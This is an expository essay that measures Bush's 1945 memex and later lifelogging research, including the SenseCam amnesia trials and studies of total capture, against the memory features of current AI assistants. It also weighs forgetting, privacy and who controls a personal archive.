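# Bush's Memex and Lifelogging as a Model for AI Assistants That Keep Records of Their Users' Lives

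## Bush's memex and the memory of today's AI assistants

The memex is an imaginary machine, never built, for storing a person's documents and finding them again. Vannevar Bush (1890–1974), an American engineer who directed the United States' scientific research office during the Second World War, described it in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 1945. It was to be a desk containing a private library on microfilm. Its owner could link any item in the library to any other and follow the links years later. Writers on computing usually treat the memex as a forerunner of hypertext and the web, but Bush also presented it as an aid to one person's memory.

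Machines that keep a record of a person's life now exist. Lifelogging, the automatic and continuous recording of daily life, for example by a worn camera, dates from the early 2000s. More recently, AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have begun to store what people tell them and use it in later conversations. The lasting record that an assistant can consult, whatever its form or location, is its *archive*. The archive's *owner* is the person whose life it records and whom the assistant serves. The *provider* is the company that runs the assistant and may also store the archive. In Bush's design, the owner physically possessed the record as a piece of furniture. The question is whether a record that belongs to the person in that way is a good model for AI assistants.

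### The desk of 1945

In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) complained that scientific researchers were publishing far more than anyone could consult, and that important work was disappearing as a result. His example was Mendel's laws of genetics, which were lost for a generation because the paper did not reach the few people able to extend it. Bush considered selection, his term for getting the right item out again, a harder problem than storage. A library files each item in one place, alphabetically or numerically, so a reader has to work down from class to subclass to find it, then go back up and start again for the next one. The mind, Bush wrote, "operates by association", with each thought suggesting another, and he wanted a machine that would select items the same way.

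Bush defined the memex as "a device in which an individual stores all his books, records, and communications" and "an enlarged intimate supplement to his memory". The owner sits at a desk with slanting translucent screens, a keyboard, and buttons and levers. One end of the desk holds the microfilm. Bush assumed that future microfilm would shrink a page a hundredfold in each direction, which would reduce the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the size of a matchbox. Someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the desk, so the owner could be "profligate" about what he stored.

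Most of the memex's contents are not personal. The owner buys books, periodicals, newspapers and pictures ready-made on film and drops them into place, and business correspondence goes in the same way. To add longhand notes, photographs or memoranda, the owner lays them on a transparent plate on top of the desk and presses a lever, and the machine photographs them onto the next blank stretch of film. To read a book, the owner taps its code on the keyboard. A second lever turns the pages one at a time, or by tens or hundreds if the owner pushes it further.

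Bush regarded all of this as conventional. He thought the link was new, and he described in some detail how to make one. The owner first names a trail, which is a chain of linked items, and enters the name in a code book. Two items then appear side by side on the screens, each with blank code spaces along its lower edge. The owner taps a single key to join them permanently. The machine puts the trail's code word on both items and adds, out of view, a pattern of dots that a photocell can read. The dots on each item give the index number of the other. From then on, whenever one of the two is on the screen, the owner can bring up the other by pressing a button below the code space. The owner can also use a lever to go through the whole trail in order, and an item can belong to any number of trails.

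In Bush's example, the owner of a memex wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently did better than the English longbow in the skirmishes of the Crusades. He finds a sketchy encyclopaedia article, leaves it on one screen, and links it to a relevant passage in a history. He keeps linking items this way, sometimes adding a comment of his own. When the elasticity of the available materials turns out to matter, he starts a side trail through physics textbooks and tables of constants, and inserts a page of his own longhand analysis.

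Bush observed that paths in the brain tend to fade when a person seldom follows them. He did not expect a machine to match the mind's speed or flexibility in moving from one association to the next, but he thought it could beat the mind decisively on permanence and clarity, because the memex owner's "trails do not fade". The trail proves its value several years after the research on bows, when the owner is talking with a friend about how people resist innovations and remembers that he has an example. He brings up the head of the trail with a few taps on the keyboard and finds it relevant. He has the machine photograph the whole trail, but not the rest of his library, and gives the copy to his friend, who will put it into his own memex and link it to other material there.

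Near the end of the essay, Bush hoped that the memex's owner might "reacquire the privilege of forgetting" whatever he did not need at hand, with some assurance of finding it again if it proved important. He meant that the owner could forget things himself while the film kept everything. Bush described no way to remove an item from the film.

### The forehead camera and the machine that learns

Earlier in the same essay, Bush describes another device, a camera that the scientist of the future would wear on the forehead. It is "a little larger than a walnut" and holds film for a hundred exposures. A square of fine lines on one lens of the wearer's glasses shows what will be in the picture, and a cord down the sleeve works the shutter. When *LIFE* magazine printed a condensed version of the essay that September, its editors captioned the camera the "Cyclops Camera". Bush pictured an investigator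 walking about the laboratory, taking photographs and dictating comments, while the equipment automatically recorded the time to link the pictures to the words.

Bush's only link between the camera and the desk was a place on the desk for photographs. Later engineers combined the two ideas. Microsoft Research's MyLifeBits project, which began in 2001 and was inspired by the memex, set out to store a lifetime of documents, messages, pictures and sounds for the computer scientist Gordon Bell. SenseCam, the best-known lifelogging camera, took pictures automatically, whereas Bush's scientist uses a cord to trip the shutter each time he sees "something worthy of the record".

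The owner of the 1945 memex desk builds the trails or takes in ready-made ones from friends and from a new profession of "trail blazers". Bush later changed his mind about this in an essay called "Memex II", which stayed in manuscript until a 1991 collection. Monoskop's *Vannevar Bush*, a bibliography, dates the draft to August 1957, while Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, gives 1959. According to Barnet, the machine in "Memex II" learns from its owner. Bush took the idea from a mechanical mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon had built. The mouse blundered through a maze on its first attempt and ran it without error on its second. Bush also expected life with the machine to alter the trails in "the user's brain".

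Bush took the idea further in "Memex Revisited" (1967). There, Barnet reports, the memex observes its owner's habits of association and extends the trails accordingly. After observing for a while, it can be instructed to search for material and build a new trail, and can do so "even when the owner was not there". Bush also gave up the permanence he had prized in 1945, letting neglected trails fade and heavily used ones grow stronger. He wondered whether a son might inherit his father's memex and carry on from there. The memex remained a private device for one person throughout these revisions, but in the later versions the machine writes part of the record itself. In this respect, a present-day assistant resembles those versions more than the original desk.

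### How an assistant remembers

A language model, the program at the centre of an AI assistant, computes each reply from the text it receives as input. It carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to supply any memory of earlier ones. A provider may also train future models on its users' chats, but an assistant does not need this training to recall a user's job or travel plans.

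During a conversation or afterwards, the assistant's software writes notes and stores them with the user's account. When the user makes a new request, the software selects the relevant notes, a step engineers call retrieval. It then adds them to the model's input along with the request, and the model replies as if the user had just mentioned them.

Products differ mainly in what they record and when. The simplest form is the saved memory, a short statement about the user that the assistant stores and reuses. ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024. OpenAI explains in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 description of its memory system, that the early version depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember that the user is travelling to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares it to talking with someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else. Gemini has an equivalent feature,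 and users can type what they want remembered into a settings page or ask for it during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

Chat-history recall draws on past conversations themselves, not only the list of saved items. ChatGPT has had it since April 2025. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food. The assistant may take this into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch, although the user never asked it to save anything.

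An assistant can provide such recall by searching old conversations when the user makes a request, as Claude does on its paid plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a body of text and gives the model the passages it finds. The user can see each search in the conversation. An assistant can also summarize old conversations in advance. In ChatGPT, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through many conversations and writes an up-to-date account of the user for the next one. This process only supplemented the saved list until the June 2026 release made it the basis of ChatGPT's memory. Claude also writes notes, sorted by topic, and adds to them during a conversation. Neither method gives the model everything every time. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*,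 the assistant looks for stored context only when this seems likely to improve the reply.

One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how memory helps the user. Someone asks what they would need to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the camera, housing and two kinds of flash that the user had mentioned in earlier chats, recommends a specific trigger, and warns that no single trigger will probably work with both flashes.

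The archive can also include more than conversations. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on files the user has uploaded and on connected services such as Gmail. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, and users choose which to connect. With mail, photographs and documents included, the archive begins to resemble the books, records and communications in Bush's definition of the memex.

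By late 2026, several leading assistants have memory on by default. Anthropic turns it on for individual users of Claude, both free and paid. It also starts on for each member in most organisations that signed up on or after October 31, 2026, while members of older organisations have to turn it on themselves. Google described Gemini's use of past chats as "on by default" when it introduced the setting to all users in Canada, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users around the world were starting to receive the feature, with Europe to follow later. Microsoft announced the same default for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, which it says saves key information from chats automatically. OpenAI's help page explains how to turn ChatGPT's memory on and off but doesn't give the default for personal accounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory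 Feature* (2026) noted that ChatGPT's free plan already had memory when Claude's free users received it in March.

### Events and general facts

An archive can contain both episodic records and general facts. An episodic record describes a particular event, including when and where it happened, such as the user's trip to Singapore in July 2026. A general fact, such as the user being vegetarian, has no date attached. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between episodic and semantic memory in people. A conversation transcript is an episodic record because it preserves what someone typed on a certain day, while saved memories and summaries consist mostly of general facts.

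Episodic records and general facts go wrong in different ways. Someone who doubts an episodic record can check it against a calendar, a receipt or another person's recollection. A general fact often rests on several episodes, or on an inference from them, and its wording may not show which. In another of OpenAI's demonstrations, ChatGPT plans a trip and recommends restaurants that take reservations because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the user once said this outright or ChatGPT concluded it from one bad dinner.

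Software also makes mistakes when it treats an event as a lasting fact. OpenAI describes a user who asks for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, flies home, and later asks which takeaway places are still open. The assistant, still using the old location, says it is about 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and lists restaurants there. Dreaming is meant to prevent this by rewriting "You're going to Singapore in July" as a statement about a past trip once the date has passed.

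Bush's desk fits somewhat awkwardly into this scheme. Most of what it holds is other people's published work, which is neither sort of statement about the owner. A trail is close to an episodic record of a piece of reading, because it preserves which items the owner brought together, in what order, and what he thought of them at the time. The forehead camera, which would have recorded the time automatically, would have produced only episodic records. The 1945 desk never draws conclusions about its owner.

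### The case for the memex as a model

Bush was writing for scientists about the scientific literature, and he did not argue that AI assistants should keep records as a memex does. Several of the questions that an assistant raises do not arise for the memex, which is a desk. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction. Its seven premises set out what would have to be true for the memex to be a good standard for the archives of AI assistants.

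1. A fuller record helps its owner. Bush's researcher gains because the desk returns material that his memory would have lost. For assistants the claim is broader: the more of a person's life the archive covers, the better the person remembers and the better the assistant can serve them.

2. The owner can really control the archive. The owner of a memex chooses what to insert, what to link and what to copy for a friend. With an assistant, the existence of settings is not enough to make this premise true. People must be able, in practice and with the attention they actually have, to decide what the archive holds and who may use it.

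3. Its contents are the owner's own and open to inspection. There are two claims in this. The owner put the material there or approved it, and the owner can read all of it. Apart from the dots meant for the photocell, the desk stores nothing that its owner cannot project onto a screen.

4. Custody can stay with the owner, or it matters little if it does not. Custody means possession, both physical and cryptographic: who has the storage, and who has the keys that make the data readable. The premise offers a choice. Either an assistant can work well from an archive in the owner's hands, or a provider can hold the archive without much changing for the owner's privacy.

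5. Its costs fall on the owner alone. Keeping a record takes effort and carries risks, such as embarrassment or theft. If only the owner bears them, then only the owner needs to agree to the record. The premise is easy to grant for a library of published books. It says more when the archive covers a life, because the lives of relatives, friends and colleagues run through it.

6. It answers only when consulted. The memex does nothing until someone taps a key, and then it shows a page to the person who tapped. An archive of this kind affects the world only through its owner, who can look at what comes up and decide whether to believe it. A wrong entry can mislead the owner, but it cannot send a message or spend money.

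7. Keeping it makes the assistant easier to oversee. Oversight here means the owner's ability to see what the assistant does and to correct or stop it. Nobody needs this from a desk. An assistant, though, makes choices on the owner's behalf, and a lasting record might let the owner find out what it knew when it made them.

The first premise gives the reason for having an archive at all. The second, third and fourth explain what it means for the record to belong to the person, and if any of them fails, the person is its owner in little more than name. According to the fifth and sixth, any harm would be small and private, which is why the owner's consent seems sufficient. The seventh adds a further benefit. The other premises do not depend on it, but it matters to anyone whose main worry is what capable assistants might do unobserved.

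The premises also differ in how the memex satisfies them. A desk full of microfilm in a private study is in its owner's custody and does nothing until someone consults it, so Bush did not have to argue for either property. An assistant that runs on a company's computers has either property only if someone engineers it, promises it in a contract or requires it by law. The seven premises describe the desk of 1945, and the third and sixth fit less well with Bush's 1967 machine, which extends its owner's trails while the owner is away.

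## Whether recording a life helps the person remember it

The first premise is that a fuller record helps its owner remember and helps an assistant serve the owner. Most of the evidence about memory comes from wearable cameras, not AI assistants, and the best-known evidence concerns a single patient.

### How SenseCam worked

Microsoft Research's laboratory in Cambridge, England, built SenseCam, a small digital camera worn on a cord around the neck. *SenseCam* (Hodges, Williams and colleagues, 2006) gave the first detailed description of it. The camera had no viewfinder, but its fish-eye lens captured nearly everything in front of the wearer. Sensors triggered the shutter when the light, temperature or sound level changed markedly, or when a warm body moved in front of the camera while the camera itself was still. If nothing had triggered the shutter for a set period, typically 30 seconds,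 a timer did. The wearer could also press a button to take a picture, or switch the camera off.

The designers considered having it shoot as fast as it could and choosing the best pictures afterwards. They decided against this because it would drain the battery and fill the memory card, and because they expected a camera that never paused to worry people more. (Many of the people it photographed were probably unaware of it anyway.)

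The wearer later connected the camera to a computer, where a viewing program played the pictures in order at about two a second, or about ten on the fast setting. Eight hours at one picture every 30 seconds comes to 960 pictures, which the fast setting could play in just over a minute and a half. The designers hoped that seeing the pictures would bring back experiences the wearer could no longer recall unaided, but did not expect them to replace the wearer's memory.

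### The trial with Mrs B

The first patient to try this, whom Hodges and colleagues call Mrs B, was a 63-year-old woman with severe amnesia. In 2002 she had contracted limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of structures deep in the brain that destroyed cells on both sides of her hippocampus, which is important for memory. She could usually recall part of a significant event a couple of days later, but nothing after a week. She had tried keeping a diary, but found it a burden and got little from it.

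Over three months, Mrs B wore the camera to nine events she expected to want to remember. Her husband wrote down the key points of each one. For a trip to a hospital in Southampton, his list included the ferry, the taxis, some shopping and a light lunch. The next day, before she had seen any pictures, he asked her what she recalled. Her score was the percentage of his key points she remembered. He then showed her the pictures up to three times, usually one at a time and then as a flip-book, while they talked about the event. Two days later he repeated the test and showed her the pictures again, and they continued this way for two weeks or more. Before the first viewing, Mr B had usually deleted any pictures he thought were no use.

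By the end of the two weeks, Mrs B could typically recall nearly everything on the list, almost three times as much as before she first saw the pictures. The couple then put the pictures away and avoided discussing the events for a month, after which she still recalled a good deal. They went through all nine events once more, waited two months, and tested her, then did the same with a gap of three months. At this final test, she scored 76% on average, and some of the events were as much as 11 months old. She had last seen the pictures three months earlier, so the score doesn't show that she could remember events for 11 months without reviewing them.

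Mr B also kept a detailed written diary of three further events, which the couple reviewed in the same way as the pictures. Berry, Kapur and colleagues report in *The Use of a Wearable Camera, SenseCam, as a Pictorial Diary* that his wife recalled around 49% of an event with the diary, compared with about 80% with the camera. A month after the diary readings stopped, she recalled nothing. She had neither pictures nor a diary for two more events, and five days later she had forgotten both, even though her husband had reminded her of them every couple of days.

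Mrs B mentioned things that could not have come from the pictures, such as someone being rude to her or the food not tasting nice. Her husband was also quick to point out when she was only repeating something she had learned. This is the best reason to think that the pictures revived her own memories, and that she had not simply memorised what they showed.

The trial's design was weak, though. It had only one patient, and her injury was uncommon. Mr B decided what counted as a key point, edited the pictures, ran the sessions and graded the answers, and he always knew which aid his wife had been using. He was hardly neutral, as the couple liked the camera so much that they did not want to give it back. The comparison conditions covered only five events in total. The diary events also came last, and the couple stopped at three because they found the work such a burden. If they talked longer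 and more happily over the pictures than over the diary, that could explain part of the difference.

Even taken at face value, the result supports a narrower claim than the premise. Mrs B recorded selected events, her husband thinned out the pictures, and they went over each event together about seven times in two weeks. Hodges and colleagues suggested that the spaced repetition and conversation had helped her consolidate the memories. Having a large archive would not by itself provide this selection, repetition or conversation.

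### Further patients

Mrs B later took part in a brain-imaging study, *The neural basis of effective memory therapy in a patient* (Berry, Hampshire and colleagues, 2009). She reviewed pictures of one significant event every two days for three weeks, and a written diary of another event equally often. Her memory of the first event had improved substantially when tested after four and a half weeks, but her memory of the diary event was at chance after three and a half. In the scanner she looked at pictures of both events, of an event she had attended but never reviewed, and of one she had never experienced. Neither her answers nor her brain activity distinguished the unreviewed event from the one she had never experienced. When she recognised pictures of the first event, regions associated with normal episodic memory were more active than they were for the diary event.

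The scan is consistent with the idea that the pictures brought back stored memories, but it is not conclusive, because a person who has looked at pictures many times may recognise them without remembering the events they show. Microsoft Research funded the study and paid consultancy fees to three of its authors.

In 2011 much the same group described a second patient, Mrs W, who had difficulty retrieving memories. She reviewed pictures of some events and a diary of others for two weeks each. Six months later she recalled twice as many details of the photographed events as of those in the diary. Questionnaires also suggested that she had become more confident and less anxious. Larger trials followed. In one, with 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, those who used the camera did better on memory tests than those who kept a diary or did memory exercises.

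Chow and Rissman (2017) reviewed the field and concluded that memory-impaired patients benefit the most and that evidence is growing that healthy people benefit too. The research has not produced a standard treatment. Barense and Hong (2025), in *An easy‐to‐use smartphone intervention that improves memory for real‐world recent events*, write that effective treatments for everyday memory loss are still scarce.

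### People with ordinary memories

Most people who use an AI assistant do not have amnesia, so studies of healthy people are more relevant to the premise. In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) studied undergraduates because enthusiasts were promising benefits for everyone. They worked in the laboratory that had built SenseCam. Nineteen students wore the camera for eight hours a day over two days. It took about 640 pictures a day automatically, and the students took others by pressing the button. For comparison, the researchers used the days just before and after, when nobody wore a camera.

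Three days and ten days later, the students had two minutes to write down everything they could recall from half of one day. They then tried to put ten pictures in chronological order and had another two minutes to add to their account. For the days without a camera, the pictures came from another student. The students also marked each event as one they remembered, knew about or guessed. They "remembered" an event if they could re-experience it in the mind's eye, and "knew" about it if they inferred that it must have happened, as with a music lesson that always falls on a Tuesday. Ten of the students took another test four months later.

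Students remembered more events when they looked at their own pictures than when they looked at another student's. To the researchers' surprise, the automatic pictures worked better than the ones the students had taken deliberately, perhaps because people tend to photograph moments they would remember anyway. This is a reason to record automatically. The pictures also helped the students know what had happened, and helped as much after four months as after three days.

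Sellen and colleagues suspected that the pictures become less helpful for remembering an event as the memory of it fades. They called this a conjecture because the decline they saw over time was not statistically significant. At least one later account cites the study as evidence that the benefit dropped rapidly after only three months, but the study included no test at three months, and its results at four months do not establish such a drop.

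Other features of the experiment make the benefit hard to estimate. The students recalled more from the days with a camera even before they saw any pictures, probably because wearing an odd device made those days stand out. The researchers could not check whether the events the students listed had happened, and at four months they had to reuse pictures the students had already seen. Later results with healthy people are mixed. In one study, 144 students went for a walk with a SenseCam, a diary to fill in or no aid, and there was no significant difference in what the groups later remembered. Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, point to good evidence that an end-of-day review improves recall, but note that SenseCam has increased false memories in some recognition tests.

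A study of a smartphone app called HippoCamera comes closest to separating the effect of having a record from the effect of reviewing it. The University of Toronto's *Smartphone app designed by U of T researchers can significantly improve memory* describes how older adults recorded everyday experiences and replayed only some of the recordings. They recalled over 50% more details of the experiences they had replayed, as much as six months later. Because they had recorded all the experiences, the gain came from replaying the recordings.

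### Total capture and its critics

While the clinicians worked with a few chosen events, other engineers wanted to record everything. The best known was Gordon Bell of MyLifeBits. They wanted to keep documents, messages, phone calls, visited websites and card payments, and to add location and heart rate from wearable devices. In a 2009 book, Bell and his colleague Jim Gemmell predicted that this "total capture" would lead to total recall. Supporters argued that nobody can know in advance which details will matter, so it is safest to keep them all.

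Critics inside the field, some of them from the laboratory that had built SenseCam, replied that the engineers had rarely said what the record was for. They distinguished five uses, which they called the five Rs. *Recollecting* is thinking back to an experience in detail, for instance to find lost keys. *Reminiscing* is doing so for pleasure or sentiment. *Retrieving* is finding a particular document or message, which may not involve remembering the past. *Reflecting* is looking for patterns in one's life, such as how mood varies with exercise. *Remembering intentions* is remembering to do something in the future, such as take a pill or turn up for an appointment. People have more trouble remembering intentions than remembering the past, yet total-capture systems concentrated almost entirely on the past.

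Recollecting, retrieving and reminding call for different designs. Pictures are good for recollecting, but someone retrieving a file needs to know who wrote it and when. A reminder is useful only if it arrives at the right time and place. A bigger archive does not by itself meet any of these needs.

The critics also objected to phrases such as "digital memories" and "experience capture". A photograph of lunch with friends is a cue that may bring the lunch back, or may only let the person conclude that they must have been there. This is the distinction between remembering and knowing in the 2007 experiment. A small study, *thanks for the memory* (Harper, 2007), found that people who wore SenseCams were delighted with them even though the pictures did not match their recollections. The wearers valued the pictures as a different view of their day, and made stories out of things they would not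 normally have thought worth telling.

In *Socio-technical lifelogging*, Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues (2012) called the uptake of lifelogging systems generally disappointing. People with thousands of digital photographs never look at most of them. When researchers asked people with large digital collections to choose the objects at home that meant most to them as reminders, less than 2% of their choices were digital. Lecture recordings did not significantly improve students' grades. Even people who had an accurate, complete record of a conversation did not consult it if they felt they could remember without it, and they sometimes preferred a quick, rough answer to a slower, exact one.

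Based on this evidence, the critics recommended finding out where human memory fails or what people most want to keep, and recording only that. This contradicts the "more is better" part of the premise, but an archive could still help.

### When software does the searching

Much of the critique dates from a time when people had to search or browse their archives themselves. Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026) argue in *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* that language models have removed that obstacle. In their view, the memex and MyLifeBits already had the storage and the structure but lacked a "navigator", an agent intelligent enough to find its way through a lifetime of material.

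The critics had anticipated part of this. Better desktop search had not consistently led people to search their files more often, and the elaborate tools for browsing recorded meetings went largely unused. Unlike those tools, a language model can work from a vague question, combine several items into an answer, and consult the archive without a request from the owner, as commercial assistants now do. The archive may therefore be used every day even if its owner never opens it.

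For example, one scholar has used successive versions of MOSS since May 2025. By June 2026 it held 110,183 segments of conversation with AI assistants and a catalogue of 163,494 files. When the scholar asks a question, a language model works out whether it is mainly about a date, a subject, a person or a feeling, and specifies a matching search. Ordinary database software runs the search, and the model reads the results and tries again if they look wrong. Each segment has a summary, a time and an estimate of the emotional tone, so the scholar can ask when a project was most worrying. Lacasse and colleagues report that questions about feelings were among the most common, and that most answers need only the summaries, not the original files.

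This is a counterexample to the claim that people do not open their archives, but the scholar, like Bell, is a single enthusiastic user. Lacasse and colleagues acknowledge that they have run no benchmark or controlled comparison, and they did not test whether the scholar's own memory had improved. They also give a reason to doubt that a larger archive is always more useful to its owner. Many memory systems convert text into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. As the collection grows, more passages look similar, and the relevant one can get lost among them. This is one of the reasons MOSS avoids the method.

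Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LightMem-Ego*, measured how often a system finds the right answer. Their software receives pictures and sound from a phone or smart glasses and divides the stream into short events. It keeps recent events in a short-term store and later moves them to a long-term store, which holds both episodic records and general facts, such as what the owner usually does on arriving at the office. The owner can ask where a badge is or what the doctor said.

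Chen and colleagues asked the system 27 questions about five videos of everyday life, totalling about 46 minutes. Human judges accepted 15 of the answers, or 56%. The system got seven out of nine right when summarising events, five out of nine when finding objects, and three out of nine when recalling conversations. For 20 of the questions, the relevant material was among the first three items it retrieved, so at least five answers were wrong even though the search had succeeded. The researchers present this as a check on a prototype and are preparing a larger test. The results do not set a limit on what stronger models can do, but a test on 46 minutes of video also gives little evidence of how such a system would handle ten years.

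REMORA, a voice assistant for people with memory problems, is designed for the uses that the critics thought were neglected. It records conversations with consent, transcribes them, and extracts tasks, appointments, names, instructions and where people have put things. When its user asks a question, it is supposed to answer only from those records, cite the conversation the answer came from, and decline if it finds nothing. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) explain in *REMORA* that this matters more here than in a general chatbot, because people can look up a false statement about the world but may have only the memory the assistant was meant to support when they check a false statement about what someone said in their own kitchen.

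Jawaid and colleagues carried out three kinds of evaluation:

- They surveyed 50 people, 46 of whom said that they at least sometimes forget important points from conversations. This is evidence of a need, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it about how well REMORA works.
- They ran a pilot with ten people who reported memory difficulties. Each had a short scripted conversation and later asked REMORA about it. Direct questions usually brought up the relevant record. The researchers report their observations without scores, and nobody measured what the participants could recall without the system.
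- They tested the transcription on public recordings. The software got 5.7% of words wrong in clear read speech, and about 10% wrong when the researchers added either moderate noise or a slight echo.

As the sound got worse, the transcription software tended to put in wrong words rather than leave words out. In any archive of speech, a transcript with such errors can read smoothly and be stored as a normal record, so an answer can later cite it correctly and still be wrong. Jawaid and colleagues have built a test of whether a system finds the right record, sticks to the evidence and declines to answer when there is none. The test has 250 questions, 70 of them unanswerable, but they have not yet reported any results, and they describe their central claim as "specified rather than demonstrated".

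None of the three evaluations tested whether a person remembers more. Jawaid and colleagues mention that an earlier audio assistant, Memoro, raised its users' confidence in their recall. That does not show their recall was more accurate, because a person who trusts a wrong answer will also be confident.

There is also reason to expect that assistants will do less for memory than SenseCam did. Mrs B and the users of HippoCamera improved because they repeatedly reviewed their experiences, and an assistant that simply supplies a name or date makes that review unnecessary. Often the fact is all the user wants, as when someone is looking for their keys. But the clinical results do not apply to this kind of help, and anyone who cites them in favour of an assistant's memory should show that the assistant also gets people to review their past.

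### The value of forgetting

The premise also depends on the assumption that keeping more of the past is good. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet governance, attacked this assumption in his book *Delete* (2009). For most of history, he argued, people forgot by default and had to work to preserve anything. Digital storage reversed this, and he expected serious harm to individuals and society, because a permanent record ties people to a past that they and everyone else would otherwise have forgotten. One of his proposals was to give stored information an expiry date.

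The legal scholar Anita Allen warned in *Dredging Up the Past* (2008) that people with a lifelog might come to overvalue details of their lives that would otherwise have passed. She also thought that the records could be used for emotional blackmail, exploitation, prosecution and social control by governments, and that existing privacy law did not meaningfully limit unwanted uses. Most of these dangers arise when other people get hold of the record, but its owner might overvalue details even if nobody else ever saw it.

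Writing, photography and email must each have looked like the end of forgetting, yet people learned to live with them and went on forgiving one another. That history is a fair objection to the more sweeping predictions. It has less force against the specific dangers Allen describes, because blackmailers and prosecutors have already used letters and photographs, and a continuous record would give them far more material.

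Bush argued that a good record gives its owner the "privilege of forgetting", because the owner no longer has to hold on to things for fear of losing them. This answers the concern that recording everything would clutter people's minds, but only if the archive shows them nothing until they consult it. An assistant that draws on the archive for every reply does not meet that condition. It may mention an old illness or a former partner when the owner asks about restaurants, giving the owner no chance to avoid the subject.

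An assistant's reminders could even affect what its owner forgets. Cinel and colleagues took 80 students around a university campus and pointed out six objects at each of eight places. Half of the students then saw photographs of some of the objects from some of the places, and tried to recall what each object was and what the guide had said about it. Later they remembered those objects better than the rest, but they remembered the other objects from the same places worse than objects from places they had not reviewed. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. In a further experiment, participants chose which of their own pictures they wanted to remember and which they wanted to forget, and the review improved their recall of the first group and worsened their recall of the second.

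Cinel and colleagues think this effect might help people who want to weaken unwanted memories, and that users of such technology should know about it. The effect would matter most when the software chooses what to show. An assistant that shows its owner the highlights of a holiday every evening might make the rest of the holiday harder to recall. The experiments covered objects on a campus, and nobody has shown how strong the effect would be over years of ordinary life.

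Bush's defence does not help with a record that could fall into the wrong hands, because whatever a blackmailer might want is still in the desk. The only remedy is to erase the record, which can be hard even for developers who want to make it possible. Early versions of REMORA spread each memory across three databases, and if a deletion failed in one, the memory could still be retrieved after the owner thought it was gone. Jawaid and colleagues moved everything into a single database so that one deletion would remove the record and everything derived from it, but they have not yet checked for copies in the logs of outside providers.

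## What it takes for a person to control the archive

The second premise of the case for the memex is that the owner can really control the archive. Microsoft, Apple and researchers at Stanford University all promise users control, but their designs have little in common. Anyone testing the premise therefore first has to separate control into its parts, one of which is the ability to erase a record.

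### Seven powers

Control of an archive covers at least seven powers:

- **Holding the storage:** having the disk, phone or film that the archive is on.
- **Holding the keys:** being the only person who can make an encrypted archive readable.
- **Reading everything:** seeing all that the archive contains, including whatever the software has concluded about its owner.
- **Correcting:** changing an entry that is wrong.
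- **Deleting:** removing an entry for good, along with its copies and anything derived from it.
- **Exporting:** taking the archive away in a form that other software can use.
- **Deciding each use:** determining which program or company gets which part of the archive, and for what purpose.

Storage and keys together make up custody. Someone who keeps a paper diary in a drawer has nearly all seven powers, because whoever holds the paper can read it, cross things out, burn it or lend it. With software, a person can have some of these powers without the others.

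A person can store an archive on their own computer and still be unable to export it or open the exported copy. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that saves pictures of the user's screen, keeps them on the user's computer, but only devices in the European Economic Area can export them, according to Microsoft's *Export Recall snapshots*. Exporting also involves a code that Windows displays once, during setup. Microsoft cannot recover the code, as heise online's *Windows Insider Preview enables export of recall snapshots* reports, so a user who loses it may be left with an encrypted file that nobody can open.

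A user of ordinary webmail can read, export and delete every message, even though the company holds both the storage and the encryption keys. Someone who keeps an unencrypted file on a laptop has every power over it except firm control of how it is used, because any program running under that person's account can usually open it.

The memex desk does well on this list. Its film needs no keys, and the owner decides each use by sitting down at the desk. It is weaker on correcting and deleting, because the owner can add a comment to a mistaken page but cannot remove the page.

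### Stores that the owner runs

A personal data store is storage that an individual controls and that services may read only with permission. The best-known design is Solid, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 2010s. A person keeps files in a "pod", either on a computer at home or with a hosting company. A photo app built for Solid doesn't need to keep the photographs on its maker's servers because it requests them from the pod. The pod's software checks a list of who may read, add to or change each file.

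The owner can move the pod to another host and can withdraw an app's permission, but withdrawal does not affect copies the app has already made. Solid does not require encryption against the host, so the company that hosts a rented pod can usually read it. Solid's permissions also control which data an app can read, but not what the app uses the data for. An assistant with permission to read a folder of letters can use them to find a friend's address or to estimate the owner's income, and the pod's software cannot distinguish between the two uses.

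*MemX* (Sun, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which an assistant's memory system keeps every entry in one database file on the user's machine. The owner can copy the file, open it with ordinary database software, and change or delete entries. Sun describes no encryption, so the file is about as private as the computer it is stored on.

A personal archive can be large and still be kept at home. MemX searched 220,349 entries in about 88 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the question. Accuracy was more of a problem. In a collection of 1,014 entries, the first result was right for 91% of the questions that had an answer. In the large collection, which came from a different and harder test, the first five results included a right entry for only 52% of questions.

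MemX also shows how text can leave a machine even though the file stays there. In Sun's smaller tests, a remote service converted each entry and question into the numbers that the search compares. Waiting for that service took up most of the half-second or so each search needed. An owner with the same setup would send the whole archive to the service, one entry at a time, before asking any questions. This is easy to prevent because the model Sun used for the conversion is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

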